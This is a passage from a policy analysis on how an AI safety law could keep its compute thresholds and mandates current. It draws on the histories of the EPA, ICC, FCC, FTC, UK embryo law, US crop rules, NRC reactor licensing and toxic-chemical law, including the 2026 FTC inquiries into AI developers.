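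The law would have to require reviews much more often than it does for air standards. If the required compute fell tenfold each year, a threshold that was right at one five-year review would be 100,000 times too high by the next. Even in the 210 to 240 days that Mark and Scher count for a significant federal rule, the required compute would fall about fourfold before the rule took effect.

Congress could write a formula that lowers the trigger threefold every year. That would avoid the delay, but the rate would be a guess. After three years, the trigger would be 37 times too high if Epoch AI's best guess is right, or almost seven times too low if Gundlach's figure is right. The formula is more useful as a default that applies until the office publishes a better number.

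### Unused powers and repeated lobbying

The most serious objection is that an agency may not use its update power. The record of the air standards supports this objection, and so does a more recent case. A 2020 executive order required agencies to identify their powers over AI, and only 12 percent complied, according to Mittelsteadt's *Shaping the AI Revolution* (2024). He blames the timing, weeks before a change of president, and the order's failure to make anyone responsible. Agencies had also largely ignored an order to list their own uses of AI, and made progress only after Congress put that duty into law. Mittelsteadt prefers a weaker kind of update, in which agencies review old statutes and recommend amendments to Congress. This keeps legislators in charge but depends on them to act.

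Duties that outsiders can enforce in court work better than powers an agency may choose to use, but lawsuits are slow. A harsh default that takes effect when the agency misses a deadline works faster. In 1984 Congress ordered the EPA to set treatment standards for hazardous wastes before companies could bury them. If the agency missed the final deadline in May 1990, the law would ban burying any waste that still lacked a standard. The companies therefore had reason to want the agency to finish, and it issued the last set of standards on time. For AI, the formula that lowers the trigger by default could have a similar effect, because a developer that thought the trigger too low would press the office to do its review.

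A default can't help if officials act but choose badly. The EPA tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024, and business groups sued. After the change of administration, the agency took their side and asked the court to strike down its own rule. In June 2026 the court rejected the challenge and held that the EPA may revise a standard early without completing the full five-year review, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber has petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing in *Chamber v. EPA* that the law requires the full review first. The ruling protects the stricter standard for now, but a later administrator could use the same freedom to loosen it. A standard also achieves little until officials apply it. In April 2026 health and environmental groups sued because the EPA had missed its deadline for identifying the areas with dangerous levels of this pollution, according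 to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Fails to Identify Areas With Dangerous Pollution, Suit Says* (2026).

Each update is also a new chance to lobby. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *NAAQS* (2026), describes the air reviews as politicized because so much money depends on the result. Shorter intervals, like expiry dates, make each lobbying victory worth less. The clause in the earlier example, worth $100 million to developers if permanent, would be worth only $19 million if a review could remove it after two years. But developers can lobby at every review, and safety groups with small budgets may not be able to keep up. McCray and colleagues suggest this is one reason public-interest groups rarely ask agencies to reopen rules. They suspect that companies rarely ask either, because companies prefer a stable rule to a better one.

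Limits in the statute reduce what lobbyists can win. If the office may not raise the trigger above 10²⁷, a developer can't escape the law by lobbying to have it set at 10³⁰. Independent scientists could also publish their estimate of the dangerous level before the director chooses a number, so everyone can see how far the two differ.

The limits also go out of date. At Epoch AI's rate, an office that started with a threshold of 10²⁶ and lowered it as the dangerous level fell would reach the 10²³ floor in three years. After that, only Congress could lower the threshold.

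## Whether broad mandates carried agencies through new technology

A statute that states only a goal should last longer than one built around a number, because new systems cannot escape it by falling below a compute threshold. The histories of three old American agencies can be used to test that claim. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) all started with general instructions and later met technologies that their founders had not imagined.

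The long lives of these agencies do not prove that broad mandates work. An agency can stay open after its powers no longer fit its industry, and one whose powers fit well can still make bad policy.

| Agency | General words in its statute | Later technology | Did it survive? | Did its authority fit? | Was the policy good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICC | Rates must be "reasonable and just" | Trucks | Until the end of 1995 | Yes, once Congress added trucks | Mostly not |
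| FCC | "Public interest, convenience, or necessity" | Cable television, broadband | Yes | For cable, within limits; for broadband, no | Doubtful for cable, disputed for broadband |
| FTC | "Unfair or deceptive acts or practices" | Data and software, now AI | Yes, after Congress cut it back | For data security, yes; for AI safety, untested | Mixed |

### Railroads and trucks

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate railroads, which often had no competition in the towns they served. The statute required rates to be "reasonable and just" and let the commission decide what that meant. This general wording caused trouble even for railroads. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission could condemn an unreasonable rate but couldn't set a new one, and Congress had to add that power in 1906.

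The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) had a general standard to enforce, but only in the industries its statute listed. Congress added telephone companies in 1910 and moved them to the new Federal Communications Commission in 1934. When trucks began taking freight from the railroads, the ICC could not reinterpret its statute to cover them, so Congress extended the law to trucks in 1935, with the railroads' encouragement. Because the ICC took on new technologies through amendments, its history is weak evidence that a broad mandate is enough on its own.

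Rules designed for railroads suited trucks badly, because a town might only ever have one railroad, while anyone with a truck could compete for freight. Under the 1935 law, a new trucking firm had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required its service, and existing carriers could object. Trucks carrying farm products were exempt, which later let economists compare regulated and exempt freight. In the 1950s courts decided that dressed poultry counted as a farm product, and the price of hauling it fell by about a third. This evidence covers only one kind of freight, but it comes closer to a real test of policy than most evidence about old agencies.

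For decades, critics had accused the commission of protecting carriers. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1952 that it had come to depend on the railroads. Congress removed much of the control over both industries in 1980. Thoms (1997), in *Son of the ICC*, recalls that the commission once controlled every aspect of how railroads ran, and attributes the change in its last 15 years largely to the Staggers Act, the 1980 railroad law.

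Congress abolished the ICC at the end of 1995, after 108 years, but other agencies continued much of its work. According to the Surface Transportation Board's *Legal Resources*, the board took over economic regulation of freight railroads, and the Department of Transportation took over the licensing and insurance of trucking firms. For the ICC's last 60 years, its authority over trucks was clear, and the main complaint was about how it used it.

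### Radio and cable television

Under the Communications Act of 1934, the FCC licensed radio stations as the "public interest, convenience, or necessity" required, and regulated telephone companies under separate, stricter rules. Television fitted the radio provisions easily because its stations also broadcast over the air. Cable television fitted neither set of rules. Early cable companies used tall antennas to pick up distant stations and sent the programs to subscribers by wire, so they were neither broadcasters nor telephone companies.

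In 1959 the FCC decided that it had no general power over cable and asked Congress for a law. Congress passed nothing, and by 1966 the FCC had changed its mind and was regulating all cable systems. In *United States v. Southwestern Cable* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's authority to regulate cable, but only where doing so was "reasonably ancillary" to its regulation of television broadcasting.

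The Court set the limits of that reasoning case by case. In 1972 it narrowly allowed a rule that made larger cable systems produce their own programs. In 1979 it struck down a rule that made them set aside channels for the public, because the rule treated them as common carriers, companies that must serve all customers on equal terms. The 1934 act doesn't let the FCC treat broadcasters that way. Congress wrote cable into the statute in 1984. Until then, the broad wording had given the FCC 18 years of authority over cable that Congress had not expressly granted, though neither the FCC nor the cable companies knew how far that authority went.

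The benefit to viewers is less clear. The FCC feared that cable would draw audiences away from local stations, so its 1966 rules required a hearing before a cable company in any of the 100 largest markets could bring in distant stations. It dropped its limits on distant stations in 1980. As with trucks, the government applied old powers to a newcomer partly to protect an established business. An AI Safety Office could make the same mistake if it judged each new kind of system by its effect on the developers the office already oversaw.

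### Broadband and the definitions of 1996

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 amended the 1934 statute and sorted services into two kinds. A "telecommunications service" carries a customer's information from one point to another without changing it, and its provider is a common carrier. An "information service" lets customers store, process or retrieve information, and the FCC has little power over it. Congress took the distinction from a 1980 FCC decision that separated plain telephone service from computer services sold over telephone lines.

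The distinction worked well enough for dial-up internet. Customers typically used a telephone company's line to reach a separate company that connected them to the internet, so each company had an obvious category. Cable companies then sold the line and the access together, so lawyers could argue the combined product belonged in either category.

The category determined whether the FCC could impose net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. In 2008 the FCC issued an order without changing the category, using the kind of "ancillary" reasoning that had worked for cable. A federal appeals court rejected that order in 2010 and a broader set of rules in 2014. After that, the FCC could impose the rules it wanted only by classifying broadband as a telecommunications service.

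| FCC decision | Category for broadband | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 (cable internet) | Information service | Upheld it in 2005 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | Upheld it in 2016 |
| Late 2017 | Information service | Upheld it in 2019 |
| 2024 | Telecommunications service | Struck it down in January 2025 |

Courts could uphold opposite answers because they had to accept any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous law until *Loper Bright*, as the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains. *Loper Bright* came two months after the FCC's 2024 order, so the next court had to decide for itself what the 1996 definitions meant.

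In *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the FCC's argument that broadband companies only transmit data while websites such as Netflix provide the information service. The judges said the definition of an information service covers anyone who offers a "capability" for retrieving information, which a broadband connection gives customers. The FCC objected that a telephone call would then count too, since callers also learn things from each other. The judges replied that a telephone company merely carries what a speaker creates during the call, while broadband customers retrieve data already stored on a computer. They also noted that the 1996 act containing the definition praised the internet for growing with little regulation.

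The judges decided this case by interpreting two fairly specific definitions, not the "public interest" wording, although opponents of broad mandates could still cite the ruling. Congress had written a distinction from 1980 into law just as the industry was about to outgrow it, which is the usual complaint about narrow mandates.

In August 2025, by contrast, the Sixth Circuit upheld an FCC rule that requires telephone companies to report breaches of customers' personal information. According to Casemine's *Beyond CPNI*, the court found the authority for the rule in section 201(b), a general provision that requires carriers' practices to be just and reasonable. That wording dates from 1934 and resembles the old railroad standard. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2025) records that Judge Richard Griffin, who wrote the January opinion, dissented in part. The case, *Ohio Telecom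 Association v. FCC*, was still active in October 2025, when the court issued a further order.

The 1934 wording could be applied to stolen data, but only at companies that the statute classed as carriers. The definition of who was covered became outdated before the description of their duties did. A mandate that gave the AI Safety Office broad power to require "adequate" testing, but fixed the definition of a developer, could have the same problem.

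Neither category suited broadband well. When the FCC put broadband under the telephone rules in 2024, it waived most of them at once, including control over prices. The judges described the FCC's record as "vacillations" and noted that new administrations had brought the recent changes. People still disagree about which policy served customers better. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group that had supported the 2024 rules, called the ruling a significant blow to consumer privacy in *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025). California, Washington and New York have their own net neutrality laws, which the FCC probably can't override because it has so little authority over broadband.

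### Unfair practices, from cigarettes to children's television

The FTC Act of 1914 banned "unfair methods of competition". Its supporters mainly wanted to protect honest businesses from dishonest ones, according to Herrine's *The Folklore of Unfairness*, but five of the FTC's first ten cases concerned misleading claims to consumers. The commission reasoned that a company that lies to customers takes them from truthful rivals, and the Supreme Court agreed. In 1938 Congress let the FTC protect consumers directly by adding a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", a phrase legislators hardly debated.

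Herrine finds that the FTC's pattern of enforcement stayed the same for about twenty years after the wording changed, until consumers became politically active again. A broad mandate allows an agency to respond to change but doesn't ensure that it will.

The FTC's broad mandate did let it act quickly on cigarette warnings in 1964, but Congress decided what the labels would say. A week after the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men, the FTC proposed health warnings for cigarette packs and advertisements, and it issued the final rule that summer. *Three Rules and a Constitution*, by MacLeod, Brunins and Kertesz, describes how Congress then asked the FTC to wait, passed a law with a milder warning, and barred the commission from requiring any other label. The FTC wanted to warn that smoking "may cause death from cancer", but the law required only a warning that it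 "may be hazardous to your health".

The rule never took effect, but its explanation of "unfair" became influential. The FTC had asked whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", and whether it caused substantial injury. The Supreme Court cited these tests with apparent approval in 1972, and the commission concluded that meeting any one of them could make a practice illegal.

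By 1977 the FTC was working on at least seventeen consumer protection rules. In 1978 it began considering banning all advertising during television programs aimed at children under 8, and advertising for the most sugary foods during programs aimed at children under 12. Mnookin and Foote (1980) point out that the proposal rested mainly on unfairness, a standard with few precedents, rather than on the better-established standard of deception. The chairman, Michael Pertschuk, also suggested that the FTC could use its power against polluters and tax cheats. Pertschuk (1981) took the title of his lecture, *Stoning the National Nanny*, from a newspaper editorial that called the advertising plan "a preposterous intervention".

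Congress then cut off the FTC's money, closing it for several days, and in May 1980 passed a law that limited its powers, which Kintner, Smith and Goldston (1980) describe in *The Effect of the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980*. The act suspended the children's advertising proposal and limited any later version to deceptive advertising. It barred the FTC from investigating the insurance business unless a congressional committee asked, and temporarily stopped it from challenging trademarks that had become ordinary words. It also let the two chambers of Congress veto a new FTC rule within 90 days. The FTC's basic enforcement powers stayed the same.

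Beales, a former director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, blames the backlash on the commission writing rules from its members' personal values with little evidence of harm. Herrine blames an organized business campaign, and notes that Congress had spent years asking the FTC why it wasn't moving faster. Riegel (1981), in *The FTC in the 1980's*, supports part of Herrine's account. Industries under FTC investigation concentrated on the bill that renewed the agency's funding authorization every three years, which Riegel calls the commission's Achilles' heel. The two explanations are compatible, because a vague standard makes an agency easier for organized opponents to attack.

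The FTC responded by narrowing its own mandate. In December 1980 it announced that it would treat a practice as unfair only if the injury was substantial, if benefits to consumers or competition didn't outweigh it, and if consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided it. Congress went fourteen years without reauthorizing the commission, and when it did so in 1994, it wrote this test into the statute. It also barred the FTC from finding a practice unfair on public policy grounds alone. The FTC's mandate today is therefore much narrower than the 1938 wording suggests. This history supports giving an agency a broad purpose with a fixed legal test better than it supports giving it open-ended authority.

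The narrower standard still allowed ambitious rules. The FTC's 2003 Do Not Call rule, which restricts telemarketing, won enthusiastic support from Congress and survived a court challenge.

### Data security and AI

When companies began collecting customer data online in the 1990s, no federal law covered the whole subject. The Mercatus Center's *Informational Injury in FTC Privacy and Data Security Cases* says that the FTC took it on more from necessity than by design, because its general powers could fill the gap. This is the best evidence for broad mandates in any of the three histories, because the FTC could act without Congress having foreseen the internet or passed a new statute.

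The main court test involved the Wyndham hotel company. Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009, exposing more than 619,000 payment cards and causing $10.6 million in fraudulent charges, according to Cooley's *Third Circuit Upholds the FTC's Data Security Enforcement Authority* (2015). The FTC called the company's weak security unfair, citing failures such as a lack of encryption and firewalls. Wyndham challenged the FTC's authority, and a federal appeals court unanimously sided with the commission. The FTC did not need to issue a data security rule first. The judges found that Congress had deliberately left "unfair" undefined, as a "flexible concept with evolving content" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Third Circuit Upholds the FTC's Authority to Regulate 'Unfair' Data Security Practices*).

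Solove and Hartzog, in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), found that nearly all the FTC's privacy cases had ended in settlements, which other companies study for guidance. They consider this body of settlements the most influential force in American privacy regulation. ICLE objects that settlements aren't common law, because the FTC's process differs so much from an ordinary lawsuit that it probably produces different rules. The objection has some force, since a company may settle even when the FTC's case is weak, to avoid the expense of fighting it. The number of settlements also can't show whether companies now lose less of their customers' data.

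In 2026 the FTC used the same powers on AI developers. It announced on September 30 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, a day after technology executives signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). Two weeks later it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

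Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that each document request runs to 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The requests are civil investigative demands, the form that the 1980 act requires in the FTC's consumer protection investigations. Congress imposed that requirement after a fight over cereal advertising, and it now protects AI developers because each demand must state what conduct the FTC is investigating and which law may apply, and a commissioner must sign it.

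The FTC's authority fits some AI problems better than others. A developer that lies about its safeguards is deceiving customers, and a chatbot company that loses users' data resembles Wyndham's case. The fit is worse if a developer with poor safeguards releases a model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen. The FTC could cite Wyndham, where criminals also did the direct harm, but Wyndham's victims were its own customers, and most victims of a pathogen would never have used the model. The FTC would have to argue that the 1994 test protects them as "consumers" and that their likely injury outweighed the model's benefits to everyone else. The agency also has no general power to require safety tests before release.

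The investigation may still lead to changes. Anthropic told investors it could bring significant costs and alter how the company designs its models. The company also warned that it would likely keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the FTC is choosing targets by the harm they might cause or for political reasons. The commission could effectively enforce its mandate against AI developers and still apply it unevenly.

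### The trouble with famous agencies

All three agencies are well known because they lasted long enough to regulate several technologies. The National Recovery Administration, a New Deal agency that oversaw industry codes of "fair competition", had a mandate about as open as the FTC's, but it closed too soon to do the same. It began work in 1933, and the Supreme Court struck down its codes in 1935.

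Studying only famous agencies that survived can make broad mandates seem to help agencies last even when they don't. Suppose Congress creates 20 agencies with broad mandates and 80 with narrow ones, and half of each group lasts fifty years, so breadth makes no difference to survival. But broad agencies deal with large industries and attract historians, so nine of the ten surviving broad agencies become famous, compared with two of the 40 surviving narrow ones. Someone who studied only those eleven famous agencies would find that nine had broad mandates, and might conclude that breadth had kept them alive.

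Narrow agencies can last too. The National Transportation Safety Board, which can only recommend changes, has lasted half a century as aircraft technology changed. A fairer test would start with every agency Congress created in some period, including those that closed, and grade how broad each mandate was before looking at what happened to the agency.

Even that would show only whether agencies survived. Judging authority and policy would require comparing agencies that faced the same problem under different laws, which Bull's study did not do. Data security would suit such a comparison because the Securities and Exchange Commission and the FDA also handle parts of it, for financial firms and medical devices. The hardest thing to estimate is what Congress would have done if the FTC had lacked its general powers. Hotels and retailers might have gone unregulated for years, or the gap might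 have pushed Congress to pass a data security law.

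## Whether legislatures repair narrow mandates in time

Supporters of narrow mandates would expect Congress to have closed a gap like the one in data security, because legislators can amend a specific law once it clearly no longer fits. The histories of embryo research, engineered crops, nuclear reactors and toxic chemicals provide a rough test of this claim.

| Subject | What exposed the problem | Repair | Time taken | What filled the gap |
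|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanting cloned embryos (UK) | Court ruling, November 2001 | Emergency Act, December 2001 | 19 days | Nothing |
| Legal definition of an embryo (UK) | The same ruling | Act of November 2008 | 7 years | A higher court's reading of the old Act |
| Embryo models made from stem cells (UK) | Regulator's request for reform, November 2023 | None by June 2026 | More than 2½ years so far | A voluntary code |
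| Genetically engineered crops (US) | Agency's own notice, January 2004 | A 2020 rule, which a court annulled in 2024 | No lasting repair in 20 years | Rules from 1987 |
| Reactors that don't use ordinary water (US) | Act of Congress, January 2019 | New licensing rules, March 2026 | 7 years | Exemptions, one applicant at a time |
| Chemicals already on sale (US) | Court ruling, October 1991 | Act of June 2016 | Almost 25 years | State laws |

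Specialists usually knew about the problem before these starting dates, so the delays tend to understate how long lawmakers took to act. The four subjects are also well-known cases, so their delays can't give an average for all legislation, but the cases do show what the repairs depended on.

### Cloned embryos

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos. The Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. They had replaced the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of an adult cell and stimulated the egg to divide. This technique, called cell nuclear replacement, involves no sperm and no fertilization.

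The 1990 Act banned replacing the nucleus of a cell of an embryo, which was the cloning method its drafters had in mind. The scientists who made Dolly replaced the nucleus of an egg instead, so the ban did not cover their method.

Ministers assumed that the Act still covered cloned embryos. According to Klotzko's *A Cloning Emergency in Britain?*, Parliament finished approving regulations in January 2001 that allowed stem cell research on embryos and treated cloning as part of the 1990 scheme. The ProLife Alliance, which opposed all such research, then asked the High Court to rule that cloned embryos fell outside the Act. The court agreed on November 15, 2001. After the ruling, nobody needed a licence to clone a human embryo, so the HFEA could not stop reproductive cloning by refusing one.

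According to *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001), a set of official notes from the Department of Health, ministers introduced a bill on November 21. The House of Lords passed it on November 26, the Commons took it through every stage on November 29, and it became law on December 4. The act made placing in a woman an embryo created by any method other than fertilization a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

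Parliament could act this quickly because the government had already promised a ban, had a large majority and controlled the parliamentary timetable. Fertility doctors abroad were also publicly promising to clone a baby, and hardly anyone in Parliament wanted to let them. The ban itself fitted into one sentence. Hansard's *Human Reproductive Cloning Bill* records the minister telling the Commons that the bill dealt with reproductive cloning alone. Research on cloned embryos, which divided members, stayed unregulated for nine weeks, until the Court of Appeal overturned the High Court's ruling in January 2002.

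In *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, also ruled for the government. The judges concluded that Parliament's aim in 1990 was strict control over every live human embryo outside the body. They read "where fertilisation is complete" as setting when an embryo came under the Act, in a phrase written when everyone assumed that embryos came from fertilization. They also thought Parliament could not sensibly have meant to leave cloned embryos unregulated. Lord Steyn added that courts should generally treat an Act as "always speaking", which means applying it to present-day conditions unless Parliament passed it to deal with one particular problem.

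As a fallback, the alliance argued that the 1990 ban on replacing an embryo's nucleus outlawed the technique. The judges rejected this because an egg is not an embryo. They thus read the ban literally, although they had read the definition according to its purpose. Both readings kept cloning research legal and licensed, which was also the government's policy.

Bruno Quintavalle, the alliance's director, had already complained that the Court of Appeal "usurped the functions of Parliament", according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Cloned embryos are covered by UK law*. He had a point, because nobody can know how the Parliament of 1990 would have voted on a technique it had never heard of. But the judges had unusually good evidence for their guess, because Parliament had chosen in 2001 to regulate cloning research. The Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision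 on cloning* treats the case as a precedent for any statute that science overtakes. The precedent is weaker where the old law's purpose is vague or legislators disagree about the new technology.

### A new definition and a new gap

The full repair took much longer. In January 2004 the government promised to review the 1990 Act, and in August 2005 it began a consultation that included the definition of an embryo (Pincock, *UK consults on embryo law*). Parliament passed the amending Act in November 2008. The new definition no longer requires fertilization and covers any "live human embryo".

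Parliament also added update clauses. One lets ministers extend the meanings of "embryo", "eggs" and "sperm" in the light of developments in science or medicine. Another lets them permit treatments that prevent mothers from passing serious mitochondrial disease to their children. Both Houses must approve regulations made under either clause. Parliament used the second clause in 2015, when the Commons voted 382 to 128 to allow clinics to combine the parents' nuclear DNA with a donor's healthy mitochondria. Parliament didn't have to reopen the rest of the Act, so arguments about abortion or surrogacy couldn't delay the vote.

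The clause on the definition of an embryo has done less. Laboratories can now grow structures from stem cells that resemble early human embryos, without egg or sperm. The HFEA says that these embryo models are not human embryos under current law, and in November 2023, in *Modernising fertility law*, it asked Parliament to update the Act. Researchers in Cambridge helped write a voluntary code, published in 2024. In July 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked how ministers had assessed the options, including regulations, and was told that they had made no formal assessment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Human Embryo Experiments* (2025).

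The update clause may also be the wrong tool. It lets ministers treat an embryo model as an embryo, which would bring in all the restrictions on embryos, including the ban on growing one for more than 14 days. Many specialists want different rules for the models, and Cave makes that case in the title of *Advocating distinct regulatory paths for embryos and embryo-like structures*. A power to add things to a list works badly when the new thing needs its own rules. An AI Safety Office that could only add models to its list would have this difficulty with a system that was dangerous for a new reason.

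In June 2026 the House of Lords debated whether the law was still adequate. Baroness Deech, who once chaired the HFEA, pointed out that Parliament had updated the Act by statute only once, in 2008 (Hansard, 2026). Besides embryo models, she complained that the HFEA can suspend or close a clinic but can't fine one, which makes moderate penalties difficult. She also complained that it has no power over companies that arrange fertility treatment online. One of these, Apricity, had closed and left its patients stranded. The minister agreed that the Act needed updating but said the legislative program was too full to do so that session.

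The British government had as much control over the timetable in 2026 as in 2001, but in 2001 a court had removed a power that almost everyone wanted the HFEA to have, while in 2026 the HFEA was asking for new powers.

### Engineered crops

In 1987 the US Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) had no statute on genetic engineering, so it regulated engineered plants under its plant pest statute. It treated an engineered plant as a possible pest if the developers had used a pest to make it. Most developers had, because the usual method relied on a bacterium that infects plants to carry new genes into the crop.

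That test depends on the developer's method, so it stopped matching the danger once developers had other methods. In 2011 the department told Scotts Miracle-Gro that it had no authority over a bluegrass engineered to resist weedkiller, because Scotts had shot the genes into the plant's cells on tiny metal particles. In 2016 it gave a similar answer about a mushroom edited with CRISPR to brown more slowly. A harmless crop made with the bacterium still needed a permit or an exemption.

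Congress had already given the department a remedy in the Plant Protection Act of 2000, which expanded its power over "noxious weeds". The term covers any plant that can damage crops, livestock, public health or the environment, so a grass that resisted weedkiller and spread might qualify no matter how its makers had produced it. But APHIS didn't add this power to its rules on engineered plants.

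The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) traces APHIS's attempts to update its rules. In January 2004 the agency announced that it might use the weed power, and in 2005 the Agriculture Department's inspector general criticized it for not having updated its rules. Genes from engineered plants then spread into ordinary crops in several well-publicized incidents. In 2008 Congress ordered APHIS to act on every problem the agency had listed in its review of such incidents. APHIS proposed a rule that year, received more than 88,000 comments and withdrew the proposal in 2015. It proposed another rule on January 19, 2017, the day before a new president took office, and withdrew it that November after commenters warned that it would hinder innovation.

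APHIS finalized its third attempt in May 2020. Under the new rule, the agency reviewed a plant's new trait instead of the method used to produce it, and exempted plants that a conventional breeder could have produced. The rule did not include the agency's power over weeds. In response to the 2008 order to improve records, it required developers to keep the same records for two years instead of one.

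Farm and environmental groups sued, and on December 2, 2024 the court annulled the rule. The judge accepted that APHIS didn't have to use its weed power, because the statute provides that the department "may" restrict weeds. But in 2017 the agency had written that harmful engineered plants could escape its rules entirely, and in 2020 it simply declared that the existing weed rules worked well. The agency could change its position, but it had to address the concerns it had raised earlier.

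According to APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*, permits and decisions from before the ruling remain valid, and the agency restarted its pre-2020 procedures between January and March 2025. One of these, "Am I Regulated", lets a developer ask whether a plant falls under the rules. The groups that sued wanted stricter oversight, but their victory brought back the test based on whether the developer used a pest.

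Congress returned to the subject twice in eight years, which contradicts the claim that legislators never try to repair a narrow law. The repair failed because the 2000 Act allowed APHIS to use the new power but did not require it to, and the 2008 order left most of the details to the agency. A deadline with a default that applied if the agency missed it, like the one that made the EPA finish its hazardous waste standards, might have worked better.

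### Nuclear reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave regulators a broad mandate to license civilian reactors of any design if the plants adequately protected public health and safety. In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), a federal appeals court called the Act "virtually unique" in how much responsibility it left to the agency.

The agency's own rules were much narrower. The Atomic Energy Commission issued its basic licensing rules in 1956, and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), added a second set in 1989. American utilities mostly bought light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water, and the regulators wrote the detailed requirements for those plants. A developer with a different design had to ask for exemptions. The rules on control-room staffing, for example, were poorly suited to a site with several small reactors.

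In 2019 Congress ordered the NRC to write a "technology-inclusive" framework by the end of 2027. The commission approved it on March 25, 2026, and the new rules, known as Part 53, took effect on April 29. NRC (2026) calls them the first major update to its reactor licensing standards since 1956. Applicants can still choose the older rules, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Under Part 53 they propose their own risk measures and show, through a systematic study of what could go wrong, that their design meets them. NRC officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by as much as half (Nuclear Engineering International, 2026), but the rules are too new to test these estimates.

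The obsolete parts were in the NRC's rules, which the agency could have replaced without Congress passing a new statute or changing the legal definition of a reactor. In 2026 the NRC issued its first construction permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years, which means regulators had approved a similar design in the 1960s under the same Act.

The NRC's reasons for waiting are less clear. Utilities ordered almost no reactors of any kind from the late 1970s to the 2000s, so the agency had little need to write rules for unusual ones. After decades of working on one technology, it may also have been reluctant to give up rules its staff knew well. Both explanations fit the record, and both could apply to an AI agency. If the AI Safety Office spent ten years writing tests for language models, it could have full legal authority over a different kind of system but no workable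 way to assess it.

Congress went further in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, telling the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. The agency now describes its job as including "enabling the deployment of nuclear power for the benefit of society", though Congress had broken up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly to separate safety from promotion. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's rules. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reported the main licensing proposal in September 2026. The following month the NRC adopted a rule that lets applicants rely on earlier approvals of demonstration reactors by the Energy Department or the War Department.

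These changes make it hard to separate updating from loosening. The draft of Part 53 would have required operators to keep the public's radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable". After the president ordered the NRC to reconsider that principle, the commission left it out of the final version, saying that its general radiation standards were sufficient. K&L Gates suggests that this could signal a wider change. The NRC could accommodate molten-salt reactors without changing its view of how much radiation is acceptable, but once rules are open for revision, people who want other changes will ask for them too.

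### Toxic chemicals

The chemicals case shows how quickly a legislature repairs a mandate, but it is weak evidence about new technology because asbestos was an old problem. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the EPA restrict a chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk", but required it to choose the "least burdensome" restriction that would work. In 1989, after ten years of preparation, the EPA banned most asbestos products. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban because the agency had not properly considered milder options.

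After a court struck down most of its asbestos ban in 1991, the EPA didn't try to ban another chemical already on sale under the Toxic Substances Control Act until Congress amended the Act in 2016. In the meantime, states passed their own restrictions, so manufacturers had to sell the same product under different rules. The industry's main trade association then supported a federal bill. The 2016 amendments removed the requirement that the EPA choose the "least burdensome" adequate restriction, set deadlines for reviewing chemicals and limited future state restrictions. The EPA banned the last type of asbestos still in use in March 2024, more than 32 years after the ruling.

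### What made lawmakers act

A court defeat makes a gap in a mandate public, but it doesn't ensure there are enough votes to close it. After the 2001 ruling on reproductive cloning, the legislature closed the gap in 19 days, when nobody with influence gained from leaving the practice legal. After the EPA lost in court in 1991, the repair took almost 25 years. Chemical companies gained a great deal from a weak EPA, and the agency's supporters could not get a bill past them.

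Scandal helped push the legislature to act on engineered crops, but the agency it instructed then took twelve years to finish a rule. Industry demand was more effective. Reactor developers wanted rules that fitted their designs, and chemical companies wanted relief from conflicting state laws. In exchange, the reactor developers got a regulator with a more favorable mission, and the chemical companies got limits on state power.

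The cases suggest that legislatures fix overly broad laws more readily than overly narrow ones. A company that must follow a pointless rule knows what it costs and can hire lobbyists. When a law misses something dangerous, the people at risk may not know about it, and the companies it misses have no reason to mention it. The cloning ban is an exception because a court announced the gap and the danger was easy to picture. The difference matters for a compute threshold, which can cover too much or too little. A weather-forecasting firm that crosses 10²⁶ operations by accident will complain to Congress, but a developer has no reason to report that it built a model as dangerous as those the threshold targets with a tenth of the compute.

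The wait is also long compared with the pace of AI. If Congress took seven years to correct the threshold, as Parliament did with the definition of an embryo, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 27-fold in that time even at Gundlach's rate, the slowest of the estimates of algorithmic progress. At threefold a year, it would fall more than 2,000-fold.

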